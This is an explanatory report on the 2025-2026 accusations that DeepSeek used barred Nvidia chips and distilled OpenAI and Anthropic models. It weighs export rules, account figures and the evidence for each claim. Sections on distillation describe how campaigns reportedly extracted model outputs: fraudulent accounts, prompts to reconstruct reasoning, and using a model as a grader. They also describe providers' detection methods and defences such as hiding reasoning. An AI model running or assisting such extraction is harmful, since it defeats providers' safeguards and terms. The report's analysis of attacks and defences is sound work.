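# Public allegations against DeepSeek over chips and model distillation, 2025 to 2026

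## DeepSeek, the chip rules and what an accusation could achieve

DeepSeek is a company based in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its main models, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. From January 2025, American AI developers, a committee of the US House of Representatives, journalists and unnamed officials accused DeepSeek of copying American models and of using Nvidia chips that US law barred from China. In November 2026 an outside researcher added technical evidence drawn from the published models. The alleged acts differ considerably in legal status. Smuggling a chip is a crime in the United States, copying a model's answers may only break a contract, and renting a barred chip in a third country was generally permitted for years.

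### The company and the shock of January 2025

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He also controls High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, according to House committee findings reported by Gizmodo. DeepSeek's skill with hardware came from the fund. Gregory Allen directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a subcommittee of the House Science Committee, he traced High-Flyer to high-frequency trading driven by machine learning, where firms often run their own data centres and look for unorthodox ways to make them faster. DeepSeek also reportedly had a stock of Nvidia A100 chips from before the first broad US chip controls of October 2022 (CSIS, 2025).

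DeepSeek became famous for two models: V3, a general-purpose model released in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025 that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek rated V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that V3's full training took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses this comparison to argue that export controls cannot fully stop a targeted country. Technology shares fell sharply, and investors began to doubt that advanced AI needed billions of dollars and enormous computing capacity, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security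 Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025).

The US government had its own reason for alarm, because it had spent more than two years trying to slow Chinese AI by withholding the best chips, and a Chinese company had come close to the frontier on American hardware. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, reported that some policymakers spoke of a "Sputnik moment", and that most of the chips were models Nvidia had sold freely to Chinese firms. Either the controls had been too loose or DeepSeek had got round them, and the accusations that followed were mostly of evasion.

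Allen thought the reaction was out of proportion. He judged DeepSeek's January 2025 models to be level with the best American models of summer 2024, and told the subcommittee that American firms already knew some of the efficiency methods but had not published them. Liang had never claimed that chips did not matter. In July 2024 he said his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. He has also said that Chinese developers need two to four times the computing power to get the same result. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* collects these remarks.

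### What DeepSeek disclosed about its hardware

DeepSeek reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text, took 2.664 million GPU hours, or just under two months. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 GPU hours, and post-training, which shapes the model's answers, took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, the total comes to $5.576 million.

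This figure is what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which engineers vary one component at a time. It also excludes the purchase of the chips and the cost of serving users afterwards. DeepSeek's table does include the 5,000 hours of post-training, so Allen was not quite right when he told Congress that post-training was missing too. However, the table has no line for training the R1-series model from which V3 learned during post-training. The popular comparison between a $5 million Chinese model and American budgets of hundreds of millions therefore compared the cost of a single run with the cost of whole development programmes.

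Within those limits the number is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that training it should take about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported 2.788 million. The estimate cannot show which chips DeepSeek used.

The evidence on that question is mixed. The H800 is an H100 with a slower interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data, and much of V3's engineering compensates for slow links, for instance by scheduling data transfers while the chips are calculating. Allen, following the industry analyst Ben Thompson, took this as strong evidence that DeepSeek owned many H800s, but not as proof that it owned nothing else. The H100 was never legally available in China, so DeepSeek had a motive to keep quiet about any use of it, since admitting it would have meant confessing to a breach of US law. Some Chinese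 media claimed that R1 was trained on H100s. The chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. A company with that many chips could still have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the estimate does not contradict the technical report.

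Later documents provide less new evidence than they seem to. In a January 2026 letter, the chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026) cited internal Nvidia records. According to these records, Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently and boasted of the 2.788 million H800 hours. The boast repeats a sentence from DeepSeek's own abstract almost word for word, so the records are evidence that Nvidia helped DeepSeek, but they do not independently confirm which chips it used.

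### Distillation, ordinary and forbidden

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. For example, a developer could give 100,000 algebra problems to a model that solves them well, save the worked solutions, and train a second model to produce the same solutions for the same problems. The second model learns much of the first one's method at a fraction of the cost of developing it from scratch.

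Developers openly distill their own models. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes how the company distilled reasoning from its R1 series into V3 during post-training, including R1's pattern of checking and reconsidering its own steps. Nobody objected, because DeepSeek owned both models.

Distillation becomes a problem when the teacher model belongs to another company. OpenAI and other American developers sell access to their models on terms that forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. A customer who does so breaks a contract, and the provider can close the account or sue. The chip rules do not apply. The House committee nevertheless called DeepSeek's suspected techniques "unlawful", and described model distillation as the "systematic extraction and replication" of another model's reasoning abilities, in a passage quoted in Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes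 Report on DeepSeek*. That definition also covers much ordinary practice. Judging a particular claim requires knowing whose outputs DeepSeek used, how it obtained them and what terms applied.

### Which chips could lawfully reach China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Exporters of controlled chips need a licence, which permits them to send a product to a given country or user. BIS also keeps the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to supply a listed company with controlled US goods needs a licence that BIS usually refuses. BIS can list a company without proof of an offence, so an accusation too weak for a court can still put a company at risk of listing. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that it could list foreign parties for acting against US security interests even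 if they had broken no rule. It gave the example of training models for Chinese companies that could support military intelligence.

The government told Nvidia on 26 August 2022 that exports of the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China would need licences immediately, according to a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). The broader rules of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed. Allen testified that officials assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses in finished A100s to slow the interconnect without reducing processing power, and sold them as the A800. The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that both stayed below the interconnect limit of 600 gigabytes per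 second. Officials had seen the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over the preceding twelve months exceeded $9 billion.

Nvidia could export the H20, a weaker chip built to comply with the tightened limits, without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the government told the company that this chip needed one too (NVIDIA, 2025). In August 2025 President Trump offered to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but the government had not put this into any regulation, Fortune (2025) reported from Nvidia's earnings call. The H200, the strongest chip of the same Hopper generation, exceeds the licensing threshold for processing power almost tenfold, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). BIS presumed it would refuse licences for the H200 until a rule published in the Federal Register (2026)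 on 15 January moved the H200 and weaker chips on sale in the United States to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, shipments to China may not exceed half of a product's US volume, and a US laboratory must test the chips before they are shipped. China Money Network reported that exports of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, were still barred in November 2026.

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the receiving office is. BIS restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) after critics complained, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), that lax enforcement had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy large numbers of chips.

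Remote access means renting computing power on chips that stay in a data centre outside China. Data centres could generally offer it to Chinese customers because BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The policy statement of May 2025 made an exception where a party knew that the resulting model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A general licence requirement came only with the rule of 19 November 2026. It applies to data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the BIS measure of computing power. About 570 chips at the ceiling of the January 2026 rule would reach that amount.

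| Chip or service | Lawful for China without a licence | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until 26 August 2022 | Licence required |
| H100 | Never | Licence required from 26 August 2022, before the chip went on sale; case-by-case review possible since 15 January 2026 |
| H800 | For about seven months, until October 2023 | Licence required |
| H20 | Until 9 April 2025 | Licence required; limited approvals after August 2025 |
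| H200 | Never | Presumption of denial until 15 January 2026, then case-by-case review with conditions |
| Blackwell (B200, B300, GB200, GB300) | Never | Still barred in November 2026 |
| Advanced chips for a Chinese company's office in an otherwise unrestricted country | Until 17 November 2023 | Licence required |
| Remote access to chips outside China | Generally until 19 November 2026, except for known weapons or military-intelligence uses | Licence required above the threshold; existing services have 90 days to obtain one |

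The dates in the export rules apply to when chips are shipped, not when they are used. If DeepSeek bought its H800s in the summer of 2023, it could lawfully train V3 on them in late 2024, a year after BIS had stopped further sales. Blackwell chips in a Chinese data centre would suggest that somebody exported them illegally, whether or not DeepSeek knew. If DeepSeek rented Blackwell chips from a Malaysian operator in 2025, the rental would ordinarily have broken no export rule, though the operator might have acquired the chips illegally. There is some doubt about the rental because BIS made assertions in its November 2026 rule about the legality of earlier remote access, which lawyers consider contestable, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

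### Exposure and its possible effects

Exposure means publishing claims about a rival's hidden activity to make it harder or riskier to continue. A company that smuggles chips depends on distributors, freight agents and data-centre owners, who all face more risk once newspapers report the trade. Officials who had ignored it may find it harder to keep doing so.

DeepSeek's accusers had different interests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek and stand to gain from restrictions on it. The House committee wanted stricter export controls and more money for BIS. Journalists relied on sources whose interests readers cannot examine, and anonymous officials could shape policy without being accountable for what they said. The accusers were also not fully independent of one another, since the committee drew on OpenAI's testimony for its distillation claim. None of the accusations was a formal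 declassification of intelligence, in which a government releases a finding under its own name and can be held to it. The committee relied mainly on company testimony, outside research and, later, Nvidia's business records.

If publicly accusing DeepSeek worked, it should have changed the company's conduct, the accuser's own enforcement, or other governments' policies.

DeepSeek's conduct is the hardest to observe, because a company that has hidden an activity can also hide that it has stopped, or hide the activity better. Some chip smugglers who were warned of inspections copied the serial numbers of servers they had already moved to China onto other machines, according to reporting by The Information that Allen cited. A switch to Chinese chips would be visible, but it might not be a result of the accusation, since Beijing was already pressing for one.

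Enforcement by the accuser is easier to trace. An AI developer can close accounts and restrict access to its models, and the US government can prosecute smugglers, tighten a rule or add a company to the Entity List. Other governments can inspect shipments or restrict the use of DeepSeek's products, but a ban on the app doesn't necessarily mean that a government accepts the allegations about chips or copying. The House committee also accused DeepSeek of sending American users' data to China, and a government could ban the app over privacy alone.

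The order of events can show whether some accusations could have led to restrictions. The committee published its report on 16 April 2025, a week after the government had told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. The report's publication therefore cannot have caused the restriction, although the two appeared together in the news. Private pressure from the same lawmakers might have contributed to it.

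## The distillation claims by OpenAI and Anthropic

### OpenAI and Microsoft, January 2025 to February 2026

In late January 2025, within ten days of R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported at about the same time that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, in the autumn of 2024. Microsoft was not an independent source, since it was OpenAI's largest investor. Neither company published the number of accounts involved, the amount of data or a sample of the outputs.

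When the developers complained publicly about distillation, authors and publishers were already suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission. The copyright essay *Distilling the arguments down* describes a backlash so strong that the developers hastily stopped complaining in public. OpenAI continued to raise the matter in private, which it had begun doing soon after R1 appeared, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The House Select Committee's April 2025 report included evidence from OpenAI.

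On 12 February 2026 OpenAI made the charge in a memo to the same committee. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI also told the committee that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to the Taipei Times. DeepSeek was reportedly about to launch a major new model, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

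In January 2025, the suspicion concerned R1, a finished model. In the memo a year later, OpenAI widened the charge, telling Congress that DeepSeek had continued distilling and was collecting material for R1's successors, which lawmakers could still try to stop.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published much more detail eleven days later, on 23 February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (each a request and the model's answer) to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic reported that the three had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April that this was the most detailed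 account any of the American companies had released. Google had also reported distillation attempts.

Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, slightly less than 1%. It attributed about four fifths to MiniMax and most of the rest to Moonshot. Citing the 16 million as DeepSeek's total overstates Anthropic's claim about a hundredfold.

In September Anthropic published a second set of figures, in which DeepSeek's position was different. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them, over periods of different lengths.

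| Developer | Exchanges, Anthropic, February 2026 | Exchanges, Anthropic, September 2026 | Fraudulent accounts, where Anthropic gave a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | None given |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | "Hundreds" in February; 5,380 in September |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | None given |
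| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Over 1,500 |

DeepSeek's July traffic comes to about 860,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba's averages roughly 1.6 million a day over three months, and Moonshot's about 250,000. In two weeks, DeepSeek had about eighty times as many exchanges with Claude as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Part of the rise may reflect better detection, and Anthropic may have chosen a busy two weeks. Still, there is no sign in the figures that being named publicly deterred DeepSeek.

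The July exchanges also differed in kind from those in the February count. Anthropic said the earlier requests had three purposes. Some drew out Claude's reasoning on a wide range of tasks. Others had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that its scores could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to favour those that score well. The rest asked for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored topics.

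In July, by contrast, Anthropic alleged that much of the material came from DeepSeek's customers. It said DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude from some people who used DeepSeek's models through coding tools, passed off Claude's answers as its own, and kept exchanges for training. Coding tools send many requests for one task, so 12.1 million exchanges probably represent far fewer tasks.

### How a provider infers distillation

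A provider can rarely recognise distillation from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Honest customers might write something similar, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

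The provider then looks for links between the accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic described synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. The prompts can also be evidence. Anthropic reported that some prompts in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek asked the model to reconstruct, step by step, the thinking behind an answer it had already given. Customers who want an answer seldom need this, but people assembling training data for a reasoning model do.

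To identify the company behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had also seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in each attribution and said it had traced accounts in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. If that is right, it is the strongest evidence in the February post, because it connects the traffic to DeepSeek's staff.

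Outsiders cannot check any of this. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but the post consists of totals, descriptions and one approximate prompt. It contains no logs, account records or estimate of how many exchanges Anthropic may have attributed to the wrong company. Such errors are a real possibility because, by Anthropic's account, the resellers that supply these accounts mix the traffic of many customers. Its September report described accounts that carried requests for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi alike. There are good reasons to withhold the logs, which contain customers' data and would help distillers avoid detection, but without them readers have to trust how a competitor of DeepSeek interprets its own records.

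Anthropic attributed the alleged forwarding to DeepSeek itself but published no evidence that would rule out an independent host. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so any hosting company can sell access to a "DeepSeek" model, and a dishonest one could forward requests to Claude without DeepSeek's knowledge.

Even perfect logs would show a provider only what a customer asked and received, not whether anyone trained a model on the answers. In notes accompanying a discussion between the AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka, Latent Space similarly writes that it is hard to infer an intention to train from API traffic. A developer might also query a rival's model to compare it with its own, or because its engineers like using it to write code.

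OpenAI's next public case had the same limits. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI posted on 30 September 2026, describes an effort, begun in the first week of July, to extract protected reasoning from the company's models. OpenAI connected parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

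### How much the exchanges could teach

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Anthropic published the number of DeepSeek's exchanges but not their length, so converting that number to tokens requires an assumption, such as 1,000 tokens for a short exchange and 10,000 for one with a long chain of reasoning. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report on the model.

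| Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 tokens each | Compared with V3's pre-training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February figure (150,000) | 150 million | 1.5 billion | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| MiniMax, February figure (13 million) | 13 billion | 130 billion | 0.09% to 0.9% |
| DeepSeek, July figure (12.1 million) | 12.1 billion | 121 billion | 0.08% to 0.8% |

On these assumptions, Claude's answers could not have replaced pre-training for any of these developers. A company with all 150,000 exchanges would still have needed 10,000 times as much text from other sources, and the chips to process it.

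The comparison is a poor guide to post-training, however, where a small amount of data can greatly change a model's abilities. DeepSeek spent less than 0.2% of V3's GPU hours on that stage. For R1, it used about 800,000 worked samples in the main round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It then fine-tuned much smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on the same samples, and they became markedly better at mathematics. The 150,000 exchanges equal almost a fifth of that sample count. Token counts are even less informative for grading, because a score only a few tokens long can be used to train a model to prefer one of several long answers.

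The quality of the training data also matters. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley trained a 13-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of text that imitated ChatGPT, from 25 million to 150 million tokens, and found practically no improvement. They used ordinary chat answers, though. To test what reasoning adds, OpenAI has since trained copies of one base model on either a stronger model's exact reasoning or only the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

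The two sets of figures on DeepSeek therefore cover different kinds of material. In February Anthropic described prompts that made Claude write out a plausible line of thought behind a finished answer, which might not match the reasoning Claude had actually used. In September it alleged that DeepSeek had obtained the protected reasoning itself, and in far larger quantities. The later allegation is much more serious in terms of what a model could learn from the material.

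Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks the February numbers were too small to show a substantial effect. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he suggests that DeepSeek used such a sample to start an internal model or run a small experiment. He still regards distillation in general as a key step in teaching models to reason before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic reported that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It gave no numbers, and most of the campaigns in that report were far larger than DeepSeek's February total.

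In February Anthropic argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models and therefore doesn't show that chip controls have failed. It added that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that calls for government action, repeats this second claim. The claim is weak for the total Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in February. DeepSeek needed no computing power of its own to generate Claude's answers, because the model runs on Anthropic's side. At V3's reported rate of 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, one training pass over 1.5 billion tokens would take 270 GPU hours, or about eight minutes on the cluster that trained V3. Reinforcement learning on tasks written by Claude would need far more computing power, so chip controls might limit that use.

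### From queries to R1

Some of DeepSeek's critics treat the origin of R1 as settled. In written testimony for a Select Committee hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that DeepSeek created R1 through the first highly publicised distillation attack, and cited a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data. He did not address whether the queries came before R1's training, whether DeepSeek trained on the answers, or whether R1's ability came from them, all of which his argument requires.

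Most of the published evidence cannot be dated to before R1's release. Anthropic gave no dates for the 150,000 exchanges, and the July 2026 traffic came eighteen months after the release. Only the activity that Microsoft reportedly saw in the autumn of 2024 came early enough, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published any data on it. "External data" is also a much wider category than another company's outputs, since it includes web pages and licensed collections.

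DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They conceded that the base model, which was trained on the web, had absorbed whatever AI-written text was already there. In a supplement to the paper, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek wrote that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books without any synthetic data, and that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. It said it had not intentionally added OpenAI's outputs during the final phase of pre-training.

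This denial covers only deliberate copying from OpenAI for R1 and its base model. It predates the claims about Claude and does not extend to DeepSeek's later models. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so the referees could examine its explanation but not the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by a researcher in AI governance, calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits.

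The training method is the best evidence in DeepSeek's favour. To make R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, its engineers gave V3's base model problems with checkable answers, in subjects such as maths and programming, and rewarded it for getting them right. They supplied no worked reasoning at that stage, and the model developed long chains of thought on its own. OpenAI was hiding the raw reasoning of its own reasoning model, o1, at the time, so DeepSeek could not simply have bought it through the API. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be certain R1 had used no OpenAI examples. He thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method showed that DeepSeek probably didn't need such examples.

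Reinforcement learning depends on a capable starting model, because rewarding correct answers has no effect if the model never produces any. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* points out that V3's base model was already good at guessing, possibly because the web text it learned from included answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI may therefore have contributed to R1 indirectly, through text that its customers posted online. That would be very different from a campaign to extract answers from OpenAI's models, and every developer that trains on the recent web benefits in the same way.

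Users have found Chinese models identifying themselves as ChatGPT or Claude, which is popular but ambiguous evidence of distillation. Lambert attributes the Claude cases to training on Claude's outputs, since a model that learns to predict such text also learns its recurring phrases. However, a model could also learn those phrases from web pages.

The public evidence makes it plausible that DeepSeek collected answers from American models, and fairly likely if Anthropic's attributions are correct. It does not establish that R1's reasoning came from those models.

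### The accusers' interests and their own training data

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, and both built their own models on text that other people wrote. *Distilling the arguments down* quotes a 404 Media headline from early 2025 that described OpenAI as "furious" that DeepSeek might have stolen what OpenAI had stolen from everyone else. Anthropic's post drew the same objection a year later. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusation alongside the $1.5 billion settlement the company had reached with authors in September 2025. That case concerned pirated copies of books. The judge had already held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the settlement shows that Anthropic had taken material it had no right to, but not that training on others' work is illegal.

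The developers' legal position is also narrower than words such as "theft" suggest. US copyright law protects works with human authors, so it is hard for a company to claim copyright in text its model generated. That leaves the developers mainly with claims for breach of contract. Toner told the Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all classified the activity as a breach of their terms of service.

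Providers have seldom enforced those terms. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls distillation an industry standard and the use of closed models for it a long-standing grey area. He says that before the recent Chinese cases, there was only one prominent case of a provider restricting corporate accounts. He also cites Elon Musk's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where Musk answered "Partly" when asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert has an interest in the issue, as he acknowledges that Ai2's Olmo models learned in part from closed models. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distill its models, so OpenAI's complaint concerns permission and competition, not the technique.

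The developers reply that the difference lies in how access is obtained. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign, and reported that such campaigns typically rely on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen login details. A start-up that signs up under its own name and trains a small model on the answers breaks a contract clause that providers rarely enforce, whereas paying with stolen cards is a crime regardless of how the answers are used. Lambert largely accepts this distinction, but would call the conduct jailbreaking or API abuse. He objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it could lead lawmakers to restrict a technique that universities and small companies depend on. Anthropic described such campaigns only in general terms, however, and did not publish evidence that DeepSeek used or knew about stolen cards.

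OpenAI and Anthropic also object to distillation on safety grounds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a copy can acquire a model's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic has argued that this could give anyone access to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That would be a reason to worry about any capable model released without safeguards, including one trained entirely on its developer's own data, so it gives OpenAI and Anthropic no special claim as the injured parties.

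None of this bears on whether the traffic occurred, since a company that has infringed copyright can still read its own logs correctly. Its interests matter where readers have to take its word, which here includes who was behind the traffic, how much there was and how it affected DeepSeek's models. Anthropic supports strict chip controls and used the February post to argue for them. That argument most needs evidence of the effect on DeepSeek's models, the claim for which Anthropic has published the least.

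### The developers' countermeasures

OpenAI and Anthropic could act without Congress or a court by closing accounts, checking customers' identities and changing what their models reveal. In February Anthropic announced software to detect distillation patterns in its traffic and stricter checks on the educational, research and start-up programmes through which most of the fraudulent accounts came. It also announced that it would exchange technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. By September it was trying to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it could remove a whole network at once. OpenAI did something similar, and according to 新智元 it was closing thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week.

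Distillers open new accounts when old ones are closed, so the developers also tried to make their models' answers less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) had explored one way to do this, by altering how a model chooses its words so that its written reasoning still led to correct answers but was less useful for training a copy. On two sets of mathematics problems, models trained on the altered text did significantly worse than models trained on normal output, although the model that produced the text was equally accurate in both cases.

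The companies took the simpler step of hiding the reasoning. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning, and prevents new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could expose it. OpenAI took comparable steps, which it described on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI chose the attacks itself, so the result does not show how well the model would resist methods its testers had not thought of.

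O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning tokens also hurts honest customers, who pay for them and need to see them when a model works for hours without supervision, because the reasoning is often where a mistake first becomes visible.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. It called this early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the estimate was based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its system wrongly flagged legitimate use at a rate below 0.1 percent, according to 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026).

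Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its safeguards would look more effective than they are if a distiller found a route it had not noticed. It also gave no separate figure for DeepSeek. If the same reduction applied to DeepSeek's exchanges, its July rate would fall to between 8,600 and 86,000 a day. Even at 8,600 a day, DeepSeek would need less than three weeks to collect as many exchanges as Anthropic accused it of collecting in February.

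## The House committee report of April 2025

On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on China published OpenAI's private complaints about distillation in *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee also accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, and using Nvidia chips that US law restricted. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, released the report jointly. Each party issued its own press release, the Republicans' titled *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) and the Democrats' titled *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

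Little of the report's evidence was new. Most of the 43 endnotes cite news articles, research by outside companies and Chinese laws. The unpublished material consisted of Chinese corporate filings, a written statement from OpenAI, and what American AI executives had told the committee in meetings. The committee published an ownership chart based on the filings and an excerpt from OpenAI's statement, but kept the documents themselves on file.

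According to the filings, a partnership in Ningbo holds 99% of DeepSeek, and Liang controls the partnership through a majority stake. A founder's control of his own company is no sign of wrongdoing, so the committee also looked for ties to the Chinese state. It pointed out that DeepSeek operates in a subsidised technology district whose government plan invokes "Xi Jinping Thought", and that Liang had studied under a scientist whose research had military uses. Both press releases misspelled Liang's name and called the company's owner "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought", although the committee had shown this only of the district.

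### User data and censored answers

DeepSeek's privacy policy shows that the company stores users' data on servers in China. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had already quoted the policy on 29 January in a letter to the national security adviser, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). The committee added that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the authorities, but it cited no case in which the authorities had obtained an American user's data from DeepSeek.

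The evidence is weaker for the claim that the data passes through China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. In February, the Associated Press reported that researchers at the security company Feroot had found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's login page. The committee stated as fact in its summary that DeepSeek funnels Americans' data through China Mobile's infrastructure, but conceded in the body of the report that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". Both press releases called the transfer covert, although DeepSeek publicly discloses that it stores the data in China.

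Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that American models also absorb users' data and that their developers don't explain how they use it (quoted in Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). This is a fair point about privacy, but it doesn't answer the committee's concern about which government could demand the data.

The committee reported that DeepSeek alters or suppresses 85% of its answers on politically sensitive topics. The figure comes from Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models, which had published a list of 1,156 censored questions on 28 January. That implies a test of about 1,360 questions, all on subjects that the Chinese authorities consider sensitive. In their press release, the Republicans left out the limit to sensitive topics and wrote that "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses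 are manipulated", which wrongly extends the figure to answers on every subject. The Democrats omitted the figure from their list of findings.

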